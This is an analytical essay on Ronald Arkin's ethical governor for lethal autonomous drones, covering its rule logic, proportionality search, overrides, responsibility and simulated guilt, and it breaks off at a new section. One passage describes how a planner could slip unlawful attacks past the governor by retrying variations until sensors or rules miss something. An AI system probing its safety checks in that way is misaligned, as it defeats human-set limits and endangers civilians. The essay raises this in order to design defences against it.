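An order to engage convoys means "if there is a convoy, attack it". The governor enforces the converse, "attack only if some order requires it". In Arkin's terms, an obligation permits an attack that another part of the robot has already proposed. This is a sensible way to restrain a weapon, but the controller and the deliberative system still have to carry out the order.

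The difference matters most when failing to fire gets people killed. The US military's standing rules of engagement give commanders both the right and the obligation to defend their units. If an armed robot were escorting a patrol and its controller failed to react to an ambush, the robot would not use force when it had a duty to, and the governor would not detect the failure.

It also affects how people write the rules. A commander who wants to permit attacks on tanks without requiring them has no constraint type for that, and has to write "tanks must be engaged" to let the robot engage any tanks at all. The demonstrations already blur permission and obligation somewhat. Arkin's group described the drone as "authorized to engage" several kinds of target, but the encoded rule for convoys was that they "must be engaged". If commanders routinely write obligations when they mean permissions,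 the obligated lethality requirement becomes little more than a list of approved target types.

### The funeral in the cemetery

Arkin's group tested the prototype in MissionLab, a program from their own laboratory for specifying and simulating robot missions. Their 2009 account describes two of the scenarios they ran. In both, a simulated fixed-wing drone carried four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs on a hunter-killer mission along a set path. It could attack groups of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks, but only inside two kill zones.

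In the first scenario, the drone flew over the first kill zone and recognised enemy soldiers gathered at a funeral, and the controller proposed to attack them. The soldiers were inside the kill zone, so the rule against attacks outside the mission boundaries did not apply, but they were in a cemetery, so the prohibition on attacks near cultural landmarks did. The constraint interpreter sent a suppression message to the lethality permitter, and the drone resumed its mission. The governor also sent the deliberative system the rule that had stopped the attack.

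Arkin and colleagues modelled the scenario loosely on an event in 2006, when American forces in Afghanistan watched a large group of Taliban fighters through a drone's camera and considered bombing them, but held fire because the men were in a cemetery. The simulated governor also withheld fire, but its task was much easier because it was given the men's identity and location, which the people watching the real video had to work out.

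The result also depended on the location, not the funeral. None of the published rules mentions mourners, so the landmark rule would not have stopped an attack on the same soldiers walking to the burial along a road well outside the cemetery. A person might hold fire in both places out of concern for any families in the procession, but the governor could account for them only as expected casualties in the proportionality search.

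The landmark rule may not have changed the outcome. The governor stopped at the prohibition, so it never checked whether any obligation required an attack on a muster. The only obligation that Arkin's group quoted concerned convoys, though they noted that the prototype used many more constraints than they listed. If no obligation covered musters, the governor would have withheld the attack even if the muster had been in an empty field.

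### The same cemetery without a map

To see how a missing fact affects the test, suppose an obligation does cover musters, but the cemetery is missing from the drone's map and the camera does not pick out its low, unmarked gravestones. The evidence generator still asserts that the target is a muster, that the robot has discriminated it and that it is inside the kill zone, but it does not assert that a cultural landmark is nearby.

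As with an unmapped hospital, the prohibition then has no effect, so the governor finds the obligation true and searches for a weapon. The proportionality search also checks each release point against the prohibitions, but it uses the same evidence, so it cannot detect the cemetery either. The governor may therefore allow the attack it blocked in the published scenario, even though the soldiers and graves are in the same places.

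If cloud hides part of the group, the evidence generator cannot assert that the target is a muster, which the obligation requires. The obligation is then false, and the governor withholds the attack. Default deny therefore protects people when the robot lacks a reason to fire, but not when it has missed a fact that would prohibit the attack.

The wording of a rule can change this. One published prohibition forbids attacks outside the mission boundaries, and one published assertion is that the target is within a kill zone. If a programmer writes that prohibition's condition as "NOT TargetWithinKillZone", a missing assertion makes the prohibition true and blocks the attack. The landmark rule could work the same way if its condition were "NOT TargetClearOfCulturalLandmarks". The robot would then need evidence that no landmark was nearby before it could attack.

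A more general solution is a three-valued logic, in which a statement can be true, false or unknown. The governor would allow an attack only if every prohibition was known to be false and at least one obligation was known to be true. The two versions would differ only when the robot did not know whether it was near a landmark:

| Landmark near the target? | Prototype | Three-valued version |
|---|---|---|
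| Known to be there | Withhold | Withhold |
| Known not to be there | Check the obligations | Check the obligations |
| Unknown | Check the obligations | Withhold |

This would fit Arkin's ethical situation requirement better than the prototype does, because it would stop the robot from firing when it did not know whether a prohibition applied. But no map is complete, so a strict version would almost never let the robot fire. The designers would have to decide how thoroughly the robot must search without finding a cemetery before it can conclude that there is none. This would be another threshold, like τ, but for the surroundings instead of the target.

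### What two demonstrations can show

In his final report to the Army, Arkin wrote that the project had met all its goals and that testing of the ethical architecture was complete. The goals were modest. Communications of the ACM called the planned system a "proof-of-concept architecture", and the funded team consisted of three half-time graduate students, one part-time undergraduate and a tenth of Arkin's time. The two scenarios, which suit a project of that size, show that the governor's parts work together, that a rule from the laws of war can stop a simulated attack, and that the software can report which rule stopped it.

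The two successes provide almost no evidence about how often the governor would make mistakes, and Arkin's group reported no error rates. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of the situations a drone might meet, two successes would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a failure rate as high as 78%. The sample was not random, because the people who wrote the rules also chose the scenarios. To support a claim that the governor wrongly allows fewer than 1% of attacks, a tester would need about 300 randomly chosen scenarios with no wrongful releases, and the claim would hold only for scenarios of that kind.

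The scenarios also cover only part of the four-case table. In the cemetery, a prohibition applied, so the governor did not need to check the obligations. In the second scenario, a convoy stood between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. No prohibition applied at first, and the obligation to engage convoys did, so the governor went on to choose a weapon. Neither scenario included a lawful attack that no order required, which is the case that most distinguishes Arkin's design from a simple list of bans.

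Arkin's group also did not compare the governor with anything else. The controller proposed to attack every enemy it recognised, so almost any filter would have improved its behaviour. Armed forces already keep no-strike lists of hospitals, religious buildings and other protected places. A drone that was blocked from releasing weapons near any listed site would also have spared the funeral. The governor's designers would need scenes in which it does better than the list to show that it adds something, and they would need to give soldiers the same scenes to support Arkin's hypothesis.

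Checking every combination of assertions would test the logic better than running more simulations like these. The rules use a limited number of true-or-false assertions, and 20 assertions have only about a million possible combinations. A computer could go through them all and establish that the interpreter never allows an attack when a prohibition is true. Simulation would be more useful for testing what happens when the assertions are wrong. Testers could mislabel some of the soldiers, remove some of the cemeteries from the map, and count how many attacks the governor wrongly allowed or withheld.

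## How the governor chooses the weapon and the release point

The governor can change a proposal that satisfies the rules before passing it on. A module called the collateral damage estimator runs the proportionality search, and if the search succeeds, the drone attacks using the weapon and release point that the estimator chose.

### The search

The estimator starts from the target, the target's military necessity and the setting. It then works as follows:

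1. It picks the weapon that is most effective against the target.
2. It lists the release points from which that weapon would neutralise the target, meaning put it out of action, and drops any that would violate a prohibition.
3. For each remaining point it calculates the "carnage", which combines damage to buildings with casualties among civilians, enemy combatants and friendly forces. It keeps the point with the lowest figure.
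4. If the carnage is acceptable for a target of that military necessity, the search ends and the governor allows the attack.
5. If not, the estimator moves to the next most effective weapon and repeats the process from step 2. When it runs out of weapons, the search fails and the governor withholds the attack.

Arkin's group described the choice of weapon and release point as maximising the chance of neutralising the target while minimising collateral damage. A single search can't usually do both, because the most effective weapon tends to be the most destructive. The pseudocode puts effectiveness first. It compares release points for each weapon it tries, but stops at the first weapon that gives an acceptable result. The governor can therefore approve a bomb that may kill a few civilians without checking whether a missile would kill none.

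The function that ranks the weapons also receives the target's military necessity and the setting, so a programmer could make it rank bombs lower in a town. Arkin's group published no such ranking, and in their demonstration the governor chose a bomb for a target surrounded by buildings.

The pseudocode also seems to contain an error. In step 4 it tests the carnage at the last release point it examined, when it should test the lowest carnage it found. This can't let an excessively destructive attack through, because the lowest figure is never higher than the last one, but it could make the governor reject a weapon that had an acceptable release point.

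### The weapons and the limits

Arkin's group invented the weapon data for the demonstrations. Against a convoy of two to four vehicles, the figures were:

| Weapon | Chance of neutralising the convoy | Radius for combatant casualties | Radius for civilian casualties | Radius for structural damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 0.5 ft | 1 ft | 0.5 ft |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 10 ft | 20 ft | 10 ft |
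| GBU-12, a 500-pound bomb | 90% | 1,000 ft | 2,000 ft | 500 ft |

The civilian radius is always twice the combatant radius, which builds in a margin of safety. The bomb's civilian radius is 100 times the missile's, so the bomb endangers civilians over an area 10,000 times as large, a little more than a square kilometre.

A second table, also hypothetical, sets how much collateral damage the governor tolerates, on a scale of none, low, medium and high:

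| Military necessity of the target | Most collateral damage tolerated |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium |
| 5 | High |

Levels 3 and 4 have the same limits, so the scale has fewer distinct levels than it appears to. Arkin's group did not say how many deaths count as "low" or "high", or how the estimator converts carnage into these categories. Any conversion would have to settle how many wrecked houses are as bad as one death, which no test could determine. A weapons engineer could, however, replace the placeholder weapon radii with test data.

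The bottom row is the most worrying, because at necessity 5 the table forbids nothing. Under the law, even an attack on the most valuable target in a war is unlawful if the expected civilian harm is excessive for the advantage it brings. Because "high" is the top category, the table also can't distinguish thirty expected deaths from three thousand.

### The convoy, the hospital and the taxi

In the second published scenario, the drone identified an enemy convoy in the second kill zone. A hospital was close by to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. The proposed attack had satisfied the rules, and the target had a necessity of 2, so the estimator had to find an attack that caused no more than low collateral damage.

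The search started with the GBU-12. At one release point the estimator tested, the hospital fell within the bomb's structural radius, which violated the prohibition on damaging medical facilities. Other points would have damaged the apartment building. The estimator kept searching until it found a point that left both buildings standing, and the governor allowed the attack. Arkin's group acknowledged that the bomb might still kill the people in the taxi.

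This result is possible because, in the weapon table, the bomb can neutralise vehicles 1,000 feet away but damages buildings only within 500 feet. The estimator can therefore move the point of impact away from a building and still keep the convoy inside the lethal radius. The buildings were to the west and north, so the obvious directions were south and east, but the taxi was to the south.

A prohibition protected the hospital whatever the value of the target, but Arkin's group attributed the apartment building's protection to the convoy's limited military necessity. If someone had rated the convoy a 5, the table would have permitted a bomb that destroyed the apartment building.

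The hospital rule also differs from the rule that protected the soldiers at the funeral. The governor blocked that attack simply because the soldiers were near a cemetery. It allowed the attack on the convoy near a hospital because it found a release point that would leave the hospital undamaged. The cemetery rule would have protected both the convoy and the taxi.

### One bomb or four missiles

Arkin's group wrote that no release point would have eliminated civilian casualties. The pseudocode supports that claim only for the bomb. The drone also carried four Hellfires, but the estimator did not test them because it had already found an acceptable way to use the bomb. A Hellfire endangers civilians within 20 feet, so it would probably have spared the taxi unless the taxi was almost touching the convoy, but the group gave no distances.

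The missiles would have been less likely to succeed. If each has a 20% chance of neutralising the convoy and the shots are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − 0.20)⁴ = 1 − 0.41 = 0.59

The four missiles together would have a 59% chance of success, against 90% for one bomb, but they would endanger civilians over at most one 2,500th of the bomb's area. The drone could also fire the missiles first and drop the bomb only if all four failed. That would raise the chance of success to about 96%, and the drone would need the bomb only 41% of the time. These figures are too optimistic, because in practice the convoy might scatter after the first explosion, so the shots would not be independent. They still show that the bomb was not the only serious option.

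The published search doesn't cover either plan, because it returns one weapon and one release point. Arkin's group wrote that the estimator also searches over "targeting patterns", but the pseudocode has no step for them.

A slightly higher necessity rating raises the civilian harm the governor will accept, and it can also keep the governor from finding an attack that harms no civilians. Here the target's necessity was 2, and the estimator stopped at the bomb. At necessity 1, the possible deaths in the taxi would have ruled out the bomb, so the estimator would have moved on to the Hellfire and might have found a way to attack without harming civilians.

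Walzer's double intention, which the search is meant to implement, requires more than this, because an attacker must accept some risk to spare civilians. For a drone, that risk would be a lower chance of destroying the convoy, but the search gives up effectiveness only when the bomb exceeds the limit. Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that sets out much of the modern law on attacks, likewise requires attackers to take all feasible precautions in choosing their weapons and methods to minimise civilian harm. If the missiles were a feasible choice, finding that the bomb was proportionate would not satisfy that duty.

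A better search would test every weapon, discard the attacks that exceed the limit, and choose the least harmful of those that reach a minimum chance of success. Without that minimum, the search would always choose the least destructive weapon, and a drone that carried a chain gun would attack convoys with a weapon that fails 98% of the time. With a minimum of 50%, firing four Hellfires would qualify but firing only one would not. A commander would have to set the minimum, as with the threshold for identifying targets, but the trade-off between harm and success would at least be visible.

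### The people inside the buildings

The chosen release point kept the hospital and the apartment building outside the bomb's structural radius of 500 feet. The radius for civilian casualties is 2,000 feet, and both buildings were full of civilians.

The bomb has to land within 1,000 feet of the convoy to neutralise it. If the hospital or the apartment building is less than 1,000 feet from the convoy, it is therefore less than 2,000 feet from the point of impact, wherever the estimator moves the bomb. Arkin's group gave no distances for the buildings, but they placed the convoy "in close proximity" to the hospital and described the taxi's occupants as the people who might die. The estimator seems to have treated people inside an undamaged building as safe.

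This might be a reasonable approximation, since walls stop many fragments. But a blast can break windows much farther away than it can damage a structure, and hospital patients can't easily move away from the glass. If the apartment building held 300 people and the blast seriously injured 1% of them, the estimate would leave out three casualties, perhaps as many as in the taxi. People outside either building would have no walls to protect them.

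The ethical adaptor might catch such a mistake afterwards. In the version Arkin and colleagues describe, the robot's guilt value rises if the damage it finds after an attack exceeds the estimator's forecast by more than a set tolerance. As the value passes successive thresholds, the adaptor disables classes of weapon for the rest of the mission, starting with the most destructive. A drone that had injured hospital patients might lose the use of its bombs, and its later searches would have to begin with missiles.

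For this to work, the drone would have to learn about injuries inside a building, which its own camera is unlikely to show. The estimator had also forecast the taxi deaths, so if they happened as forecast, there would be no excess to trigger the comparison.

### Suppression and transformation

Arkin's group introduced the governor in 2009 as a "transformer/suppressor" of lethal action, but their formal definition covered only suppression. Under that definition, the governor either confirmed that a lethal response was acceptable or mapped it onto the null response, ø, meaning no lethal action. In their 2012 article, Arkin and colleagues added the option of mapping it onto "an alternative ethically acceptable response". That fits the prototype better, because the estimator already modified attacks in 2009.

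If ρ is the proposed attack and *G*(ρ) is what the governor sends to the weapons, a governor that could only suppress would have two possible outputs:

*G*(ρ) = ρ or ø

The prototype's outputs are:

*G*(ρ) = (*t*, *w*, *x*) or ø

Here *t* is the target in the original proposal, *w* is the weapon the estimator selects and *x* is the release point.

A governor that can only allow or block an attack as proposed can't make that attack worse. The prototype doesn't guarantee this. Arkin's group did not say whether the controller's command specifies a weapon. If it does, the controller could propose a Hellfire and the governor could replace it with a GBU-12, because the search always starts with the most effective weapon, regardless of which one was proposed. If the command leaves the weapon open, the governor is making a decision that a human crew would consider part of planning the attack.

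"Suppression-only" is therefore accurate for the stage that checks prohibitions and obligations, but not for the governor as a whole. The governor determines how the drone attacks and, by moving the point of impact, which civilians are in danger. It can't start an attack, because it runs only when the controller proposes one. It also can't pick a new target, because the estimator takes the target as an input and returns only a weapon and a release point.

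The 2012 definition allows more than the program does. Read literally, an "alternative ethically acceptable response" to a forbidden attack could be an attack on a different convoy. No published algorithm does this, but an engineer working from the definition alone would need to add a rule that the target must stay the same, to keep the governor from becoming a second source of targets.

### Can a program judge proportionality?

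Many critics accept that software can choose a less harmful bomb but deny that it can judge whether an attack is proportionate. *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (Sharkey, 2012) separates an "easy" proportionality problem from a "hard" one. The easy problem is choosing and aiming a weapon to reduce collateral damage, which the US military already did with software called "bugsplat". The hard problem is deciding whether to use force at all, given the civilian lives at stake and the expected military advantage.

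Sharkey gives the example of a strike near a school with 200 children. Good software might choose a bomb that kills 50 of them instead of all 200, but the lower death toll would not show that the strike was justified. Someone would still have to ask what the strike would achieve and whether the deaths would turn the local population against the attackers. He regards this as a qualitative human judgment that belongs to a commander who can be held accountable.

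He also objected that Arkin's software depends entirely on information from systems that others have yet to develop. This is a fair criticism of the estimator, which relies on the drone's perception and maps to locate civilians. His claim that the software has no inference engine is wrong about the prototype, whose constraint interpreter is a very simple inference engine.

The prototype does give an answer to the hard problem. If 50 dead children count as "high" collateral damage, the governor forbids the strike at necessity 1 to 4 and permits it at necessity 5. But the program only looks up a judgment that people made when they filled in the table and rated the target, without weighing anything itself. Sharkey's objection defeats any claim that the governor judges proportionality for itself, but it is weaker against the claim that a robot can respect limits that people have set.

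The best evidence for the weaker claim is that armed forces already work with numerical limits. The US military's method for estimating collateral damage has five levels. At the early levels, officers check whether civilian buildings lie within a weapon's hazard area. At later levels, they consider changing the weapon or how it is used. At the last, they estimate casualties by multiplying the affected area by the density of people there and the share likely to be hurt. With 10,000 square feet of affected housing, five people per 1,000 square feet and a quarter of them hurt, the estimate would be 12.5 casualties. This method counts people inside buildings, which the prototype apparently did not, and a computer can do the arithmetic as well as an officer can.

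Armies have also set numerical limits on expected civilian deaths, but they use them differently. The New York Times reported in July 2003 that US air commanders in Iraq needed the defence secretary's approval for any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. They proposed more than 50 such strikes, and he approved them all. The limit determined who made the judgment, and a person still considered each strike. The governor's table is stricter above its limit, where it forbids the attack, but more permissive below it, where nobody considers the individual case.

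Numerical limits can also be very loose. +972 Magazine reported in 2024 that, early in the war in Gaza, the Israeli military allowed officers to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant that Lavender had marked. The military disputed this account. A governor given those limits would apply them as reliably as stricter ones.

Lawyers disagree more about the technology's legal implications than about the technology itself. A contributor to the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog suggested giving protected objects such as schools a high factor in the damage calculation, but conceded that nobody has yet found a way to quantify the final weighing. Rebecca Crootof, a legal scholar, agreed there that people cannot at present delegate the proportionality analysis to a machine. She argued that this does not make autonomous weapons unlawful, because a commander can do the analysis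 before authorising their use. She also cited a South Korean sentry robot in the demilitarised zone that can reportedly select and engage targets by itself, though its operators are said to run it in a mode that requires human approval.

In *Out of the loop*, a 2013 law article, Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher argue that the law may not demand more of autonomous weapons than of weapons that people operate. They are discussing how to tell civilians from combatants, but the point matters here too. Human commanders have no agreed formula for weighing civilian deaths against military advantage either, so the lack of one can't by itself disqualify a machine. However, a commander can explain a decision and reconsider it when the facts change, whereas the estimator keeps using the same table.

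Crootof's answer works best when the commander can foresee the attacks the weapon might make. A commander launching a weapon against warships in an empty stretch of sea can reasonably conclude beforehand that any attack it makes will be proportionate. Arkin's drone flew over two kill zones, one containing a hospital and a crowded apartment building. Its commander could not have known that a taxi would be beside a convoy, and could only have decided in advance that "low" damage would be acceptable for such targets.

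The estimator assesses each attack separately, and the published search keeps no running total. If the drone found ten convoys with a taxi beside each, it could approve ten attacks, each with low collateral damage, and kill the occupants of all ten taxis. A commander who authorises the whole mission in advance would therefore need a limit on the total expected deaths, at which the drone would have to stop attacking and request a new decision.

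## What happens after the governor refuses

When a proposed attack fails the test, the constraint interpreter sends a suppression message to the lethality permitter, the gate in front of the weapons. The permitter changes the outgoing command into one without lethal force, doing no reasoning of its own. In the prototype, the drone then carries on with its mission. The governor also notifies the operator and the deliberative system, which may replan.

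### What the planner receives

The notification names the constraints that stopped the attack. Arkin and colleagues wanted this to support both tactical and mission replanning. A tactical change might be to follow a convoy until it leaves the hospital, and a mission change might be to abandon that kill zone and search another. The researchers published no procedure for either, and in the cemetery demonstration the drone flew on, so the prototype has not demonstrated replanning.

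The algorithm's instructions depend on the reason for the refusal. If a prohibition applies, the robot must "report and replan", unless the target has surrendered or is wounded, in which case the robot tells friendly forces to take a prisoner. If no obligation applies, or if the proportionality search fails, the only instruction is to continue the mission. In the accompanying text, the governor also informs the deliberative system of any constraint that was not satisfied, including the obligations.

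Some refusals are more informative than others. The reason "near a medical facility" suggests waiting or looking elsewhere. A failed proportionality search returns only "failure", so the planner might not learn that, for example, a taxi was the obstacle and the same attack could pass once the taxi left.

The governor tests every proposal afresh, and the published design gives it no memory of its refusals. Retesting makes sense when the facts change, but the prototype's controller proposes an attack on every enemy it recognises. Unless the deliberative system intervenes, the controller may propose the same attack repeatedly while the target stays in view.

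### Twenty proposals

Suppose that the governor wrongly allows 2% of the unlawful attacks that reach it, and that the planner proposes 20 of them. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one attack gets through is:

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33

At a hypothetical error rate of 2% per proposal, with independent errors, the chance of at least one error is about one in three over a mission with 20 proposals and 64% over one with 50.

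Independence is a reasonable assumption if the 20 proposals concern different targets in different places, but a poor one if the planner keeps proposing the same attack. When a cemetery is missing from the map, for example, the gap affects every proposal to attack the people in it. The governor then lets the first one through, so further attempts add no risk. If each proposal has a 2% chance of wrongly passing, the chance that at least one passes can range from 2%, when all the errors coincide, to 40%, when no two do.

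The total can exceed 40% if the planner adapts to refusals, because its later proposals may then have more than a 2% chance of passing. Suppose the drone's camera spots a clinic that the map omits, and the governor refuses the attack. A planner that searches for an acceptable version of the same attack might try again from an angle where trees hide the clinic. It can find the places where the sensors or the rules fail just by trying variations until one passes, even if nobody programmed it to evade the rules.

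Sensor noise can have a similar effect without any search. If the certainty that a farmer is a combatant fluctuates around 0.85, an occasional reading may cross the 0.95 threshold by chance. The governor tests each proposal separately, so the earlier, lower readings do not count against it.

If each evaluation is independent, a limit of three proposals per target would cut the chance of a wrongful attack on that target from 33% to about 6%. The count would have to stay with the target when the planner changes the angle of approach, because otherwise each change would allow three more attempts. The limit would also block some lawful attacks, such as one on a convoy that drives away from a hospital after the third refusal. A better rule would allow another attempt only when a fact behind the refusal had changed, and would treat a clinic as still there when trees block the view of it.

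Requiring three passes in a row before releasing a weapon would help more against random noise. If each proposal has an independent 2% chance of wrongly passing, the chance of three wrong passes in a row anywhere in 20 proposals is below 0.015%. Neither measure helps with the unmapped cemetery, because every proposal there passes.

### Overriding the governor

People can reverse the governor's answer in both directions, through the responsibility advisor. The authorisation they need depends on the direction.

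A single operator at the console can immediately stop an attack that the governor has allowed, without having to read an explanation first. Arkin compared this to "a big red button" when he spoke to Communications of the ACM. The interface should also show the operator which orders the robot will not carry out.

In the design by Arkin and colleagues, two people, ideally the operator and the operator's immediate superior, must approve an attack that the governor has refused. Each sends a separate validated message, in a fixed order, and neither message may originate on the robot. The operator first sees every prohibition the attack would violate, with an explanation, any relevant expert opinion and, on request, the underlying law. The operator must check off each violation before the system lifts the corresponding constraint.

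The system then logs the override and notifies lawyers. In the 2009 paper, it contacts US military legal counsel and "International Authorities", but Arkin mentioned only military lawyers to the magazine. He hoped the message would discourage soldiers from attacking illegally.

Arkin and colleagues were unsure whether this second kind of override should exist. They drew on Walzer, who allows leaders to break the laws of war only in the face of an "imminent catastrophe" and thinks they must bear the guilt for doing so. Arkin and colleagues reserved that choice for people, but also suggested that it might be wise to leave the override out, so that the system could err only by not firing. That claim is too strong, because even if operators can't force an unlawful attack, the governor can still allow one by mistake.

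The paper combines the governor's setting with the operator's override through an exclusive OR, a logical operation that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true:

| Governor's setting | Operator's override | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold | Off | Cannot fire |
| Withhold | On | Can fire |
| Allow | Off | Can fire |
| Allow | On | Cannot fire |

Taken literally, this table contains a hazard that the paper does not discuss. Suppose the governor allows an attack on a convoy and the operator presses the stop button, which turns the override on. A minute later the convoy reaches a hospital, and the governor changes its setting to "withhold". If the override is still on, the result is now "can fire", even though only one person has acted, and did so to prevent an attack.

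The text also describes the emergency stop as setting the permission to false, which would avoid the problem if engineers built it that way. Separate signals for "stop" and "release" would be safer, with "stop" always overriding "release".

Once an override permits force, Arkin and colleagues no longer count the machine as autonomous. They treat it as an extension of the soldier and assign all responsibility for what it does to the people who authorised the override. The software should still check the attack against the rules and warn the operator of any violation before the weapon can fire. If appropriate, it should also tell the operator that no order requires the attack.

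### Accepting responsibility in advance

On a mission without overrides, somebody still has to answer for what the robot does. The advisor deals with this before the robot leaves. Arkin and colleagues partly implemented it in MissionLab, as a gatekeeper to the software that specifies missions:

1. The operator enters a name, a military ID number and the date of the latest training, and a server checks them.
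2. The operator chooses from a list of missions that a commander has already approved.
3. The software presents the mission's obligations one at a time, each followed by related cases from the news.
4. It presents any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training.
5. The operator types their name to accept responsibility, and the advisor passes the rules to the governor.

The paper also assigns responsibility to the people who write the rules of engagement and to those who translate them into code.

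To test the advisor, an experimenter played a naive user preparing two missions, one of which was the cemetery mission. The advisor told the user about an obligation to fire on targets and a ban on firing near cultural property. If the governor's demonstration used the same obligation, the ban probably decided the outcome at the funeral.

The other mission came from a video in which an American Apache helicopter fired on three insurgents planting a bomb, and the pilot was then told to kill a wounded survivor. For this mission, the advisor presented the user's duties towards prisoners of war.

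This test shows that the software displays the right rules, but not that seeing them changes how operators behave. The group said its experiments on that question were still under way. One reason to doubt the effect is that an operator who has clicked through the same screens before thirty missions may have stopped reading them.

### Can anybody fairly be held responsible?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow raised a deeper objection in his article *Killer Robots*. He argued that a war can be fought justly only if somebody can be held responsible for the crimes committed in it. He considered whether the programmer, the commanding officer or the machine could be held responsible for the crimes of a fully autonomous robot.

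Neither the programmer nor the commander who sends the robot out can control what it will choose to do once it acts on its own. Punishing a machine achieves nothing, because it cannot suffer. An army could still blame the commander, but in Sparrow's view, as Arkin and colleagues report it, this would be unjust to the commander and to the casualties. He granted that robots might one day distinguish war crimes from legitimate force, so better sensors would not answer his objection.

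Arkin and colleagues replied that armies already use weapons that apply lethal force with some autonomy, such as cruise missiles and the Phalanx, a gun that defends ships against incoming missiles. Few people think these weapons are unethical on the grounds that there is nobody to blame. They added that Sparrow had overlooked the possibility of building the laws of war into the robot. Most importantly, they thought the advisor could make responsibility explicit at every step, although they conceded that expecting it to solve every problem would be naive.

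Arkin and colleagues' argument also relies on people being able to inspect the robot's rules. A soldier who pleads that he was following orders has to show what he believed at the time, but a robot's encoded beliefs can be read directly, so responsibility falls on the people who designed, deployed and commanded it. For the same reason, they did not advocate neural networks or similar kinds of machine learning for the ethical components. They cited the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who described a "responsibility gap" that arises when a machine learns behaviour its operator cannot predict.

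The reply works well for some failures. If two officers override the hospital rule, they have chosen the attack and can be held responsible for it. If an officer writes a reckless order to attack every vehicle on a road, the order is on record with the names of those who accepted it.

Having an operator accept responsibility by typing a name before take-off works less well when the perceptual system mistakes a farmer for a fighter. The operator could not have foreseen that particular mistake, and agreeing to take the blame did not give them control over it. Sparrow's objection was about whether the blame would be fair, and the operator's agreement doesn't settle that. The ban on opaque learning doesn't help either. It covers only the ethical components, so Matthias's responsibility gap would reappear in any learned classifier that labels the targets.

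If the robot's certainties are calibrated, a commander who sets the threshold can foresee roughly how many targets it may misidentify, though not which ones. It seems fair to hold the commander responsible for accepting that risk, much as an artillery officer is responsible for firing an inaccurate gun near a village. This responsibility is weaker than guilt for a deliberate killing, and it applies only if someone has told the commander the true error rate.

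### Simulated guilt

The ethical adaptor reacts to harm that the robot has already caused. Arkin and Ulam introduced the prototype in *An ethical adaptor* (2009), and Arkin and colleagues state that its guilt value is not a feeling. Arkin's *Moral Emotions for Robots* gives the adaptor's purpose as making events that caused guilt less likely to recur.

To compare the harm with the governor's forecast, the robot estimates the damage after each attack from its own sensors and from reports by people on the ground. Criticism from operators can also add guilt. The amount comes from a formula that the group adapted from a psychological model of guilt by Smits and De Boeck:

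guilt added = *a* × (*w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + *w*₃*c*₃ + *w*₄*c*₄ + *b* − θ)

The factor *a* shrinks as the mission becomes more important, from 1 for low military necessity to 0.75 for medium and 0.5 for high. Operators' input determines *b*, and θ is a guilt threshold for the individual robot. Each *c* measures one kind of harm and each *w* is its weight. The designers chose the weights arbitrarily:

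| Harm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Friendly casualties | Infinite |
| Civilian casualties | 1 |
| Civilian casualties beyond what the target's military necessity allows | 50 |
| Damage to civilian buildings beyond what that necessity allows | 25 |

In the simulation that Arkin and colleagues describe, an unmanned helicopter with bombs, Hellfire missiles and a chain gun patrolled between two kill zones. It bombed an enemy unit in the first zone after forecasting no harm to civilians or buildings. Ground forces then found that two civilians had died, and the robot saw that a nearby building was badly damaged. The adaptor counted each forecast as one level too low. The mission had medium necessity, and the example left out *b* and θ, so the calculation was:

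0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

This exceeded the limit for bombs, and the adaptor disabled them. In the second zone the helicopter had to use a Hellfire, which again killed more civilians than forecast. The guilt value reached its maximum of 100, and the adaptor disabled every weapon. The robot could then continue only as a scout.

The calculation is ambiguous because the weights of 50 and 25 are supposed to apply to harm beyond what military necessity allows, but the example applies them to harm beyond the forecast. Under the governor's table, the "low" damage in the example would be acceptable for a target of medium necessity.

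Almost all the guilt came from the forecasting errors, and the two deaths added only 1.5 points. If more civilians died than forecast, but the total stayed within the forecast category, each death would add 0.75. Starting from zero guilt, it would then take 134 deaths to disarm the robot on a mission of medium necessity, and 200 on one of high necessity. The designers presented their numbers as placeholders, and better weights could fix this. The factor *a* is harder to defend, because the governor has already allowed more harm for an important target, and the adaptor then reacts less strongly if the harm exceeds that allowance.

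The infinite weight, meant to disarm the robot after any friendly casualty, also needs careful programming. In standard computer arithmetic, zero friendly casualties multiplied by infinity gives "not a number", and testing whether that value exceeds a limit always returns false. The prototype evidently avoided this, since it reached 57.75, but a carelessly written version would never disable a weapon.

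### Restricting the weapons without correcting the planner

*Could Artificial Morals and Emotions Make Robots Safer?*, an article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, objects that simulated guilt works only after the robot has done something terrible. This is true, and Arkin accepts it. But the adaptor can still limit the harm from an undiscovered fault, because a second attack with a smaller weapon is better than a second attack with a bomb.

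The adaptor does not repair the fault. In the simulation, the robot underestimated civilian casualties with a bomb and then did so again with a missile. The adaptor had changed which weapons the robot could use, but not its perception, its forecasts or the way the controller proposed attacks. Because the designers wrote the scenario, it cannot show how often this would happen, but it illustrates the weakness of the method.

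The design includes a review after the mission that could turn the causes of the guilt into new prohibitions, but Arkin and colleagues had not implemented it. Even if they had, the new rules would go to the governor, and the controller could keep proposing the same attacks. The operators' overrides do not change the controller either. Of these parts, only the notification of a refusal reaches the planner, and the published work does not specify what the planner should do with it.

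In the implemented version, refusals do not add guilt. A planner could propose 20 unlawful attacks, have the governor block them all, and finish the mission with every weapon still available, unless an operator noticed the reports and criticised the robot. Those refusals are the best early evidence of a fault in the planner, and engineers could act on them before anybody has died. If the governor blocked 15 of the 20 attacks because of cultural landmarks, engineers would know to give the controller a map of the landmarks before the next flight.

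The adaptor could also count refusals as near misses and disable the drone's weapons once the count reached a limit. This method would not suit the prototype, because its controller proposes so many attacks that the adaptor would soon disarm the drone. It would require a controller that normally proposes only lawful attacks, so that repeated refusals meant something had gone wrong.

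## Why the governor withholds actions and does not originate them

The governor stops a bad attack but leaves the planner that proposed it unchanged. Arkin could instead have had the robot use the same rules to work out which attacks to make. He gave several reasons for preferring a component that withholds attacks, and others that he did not state follow from the design.

### The reasons Arkin gave

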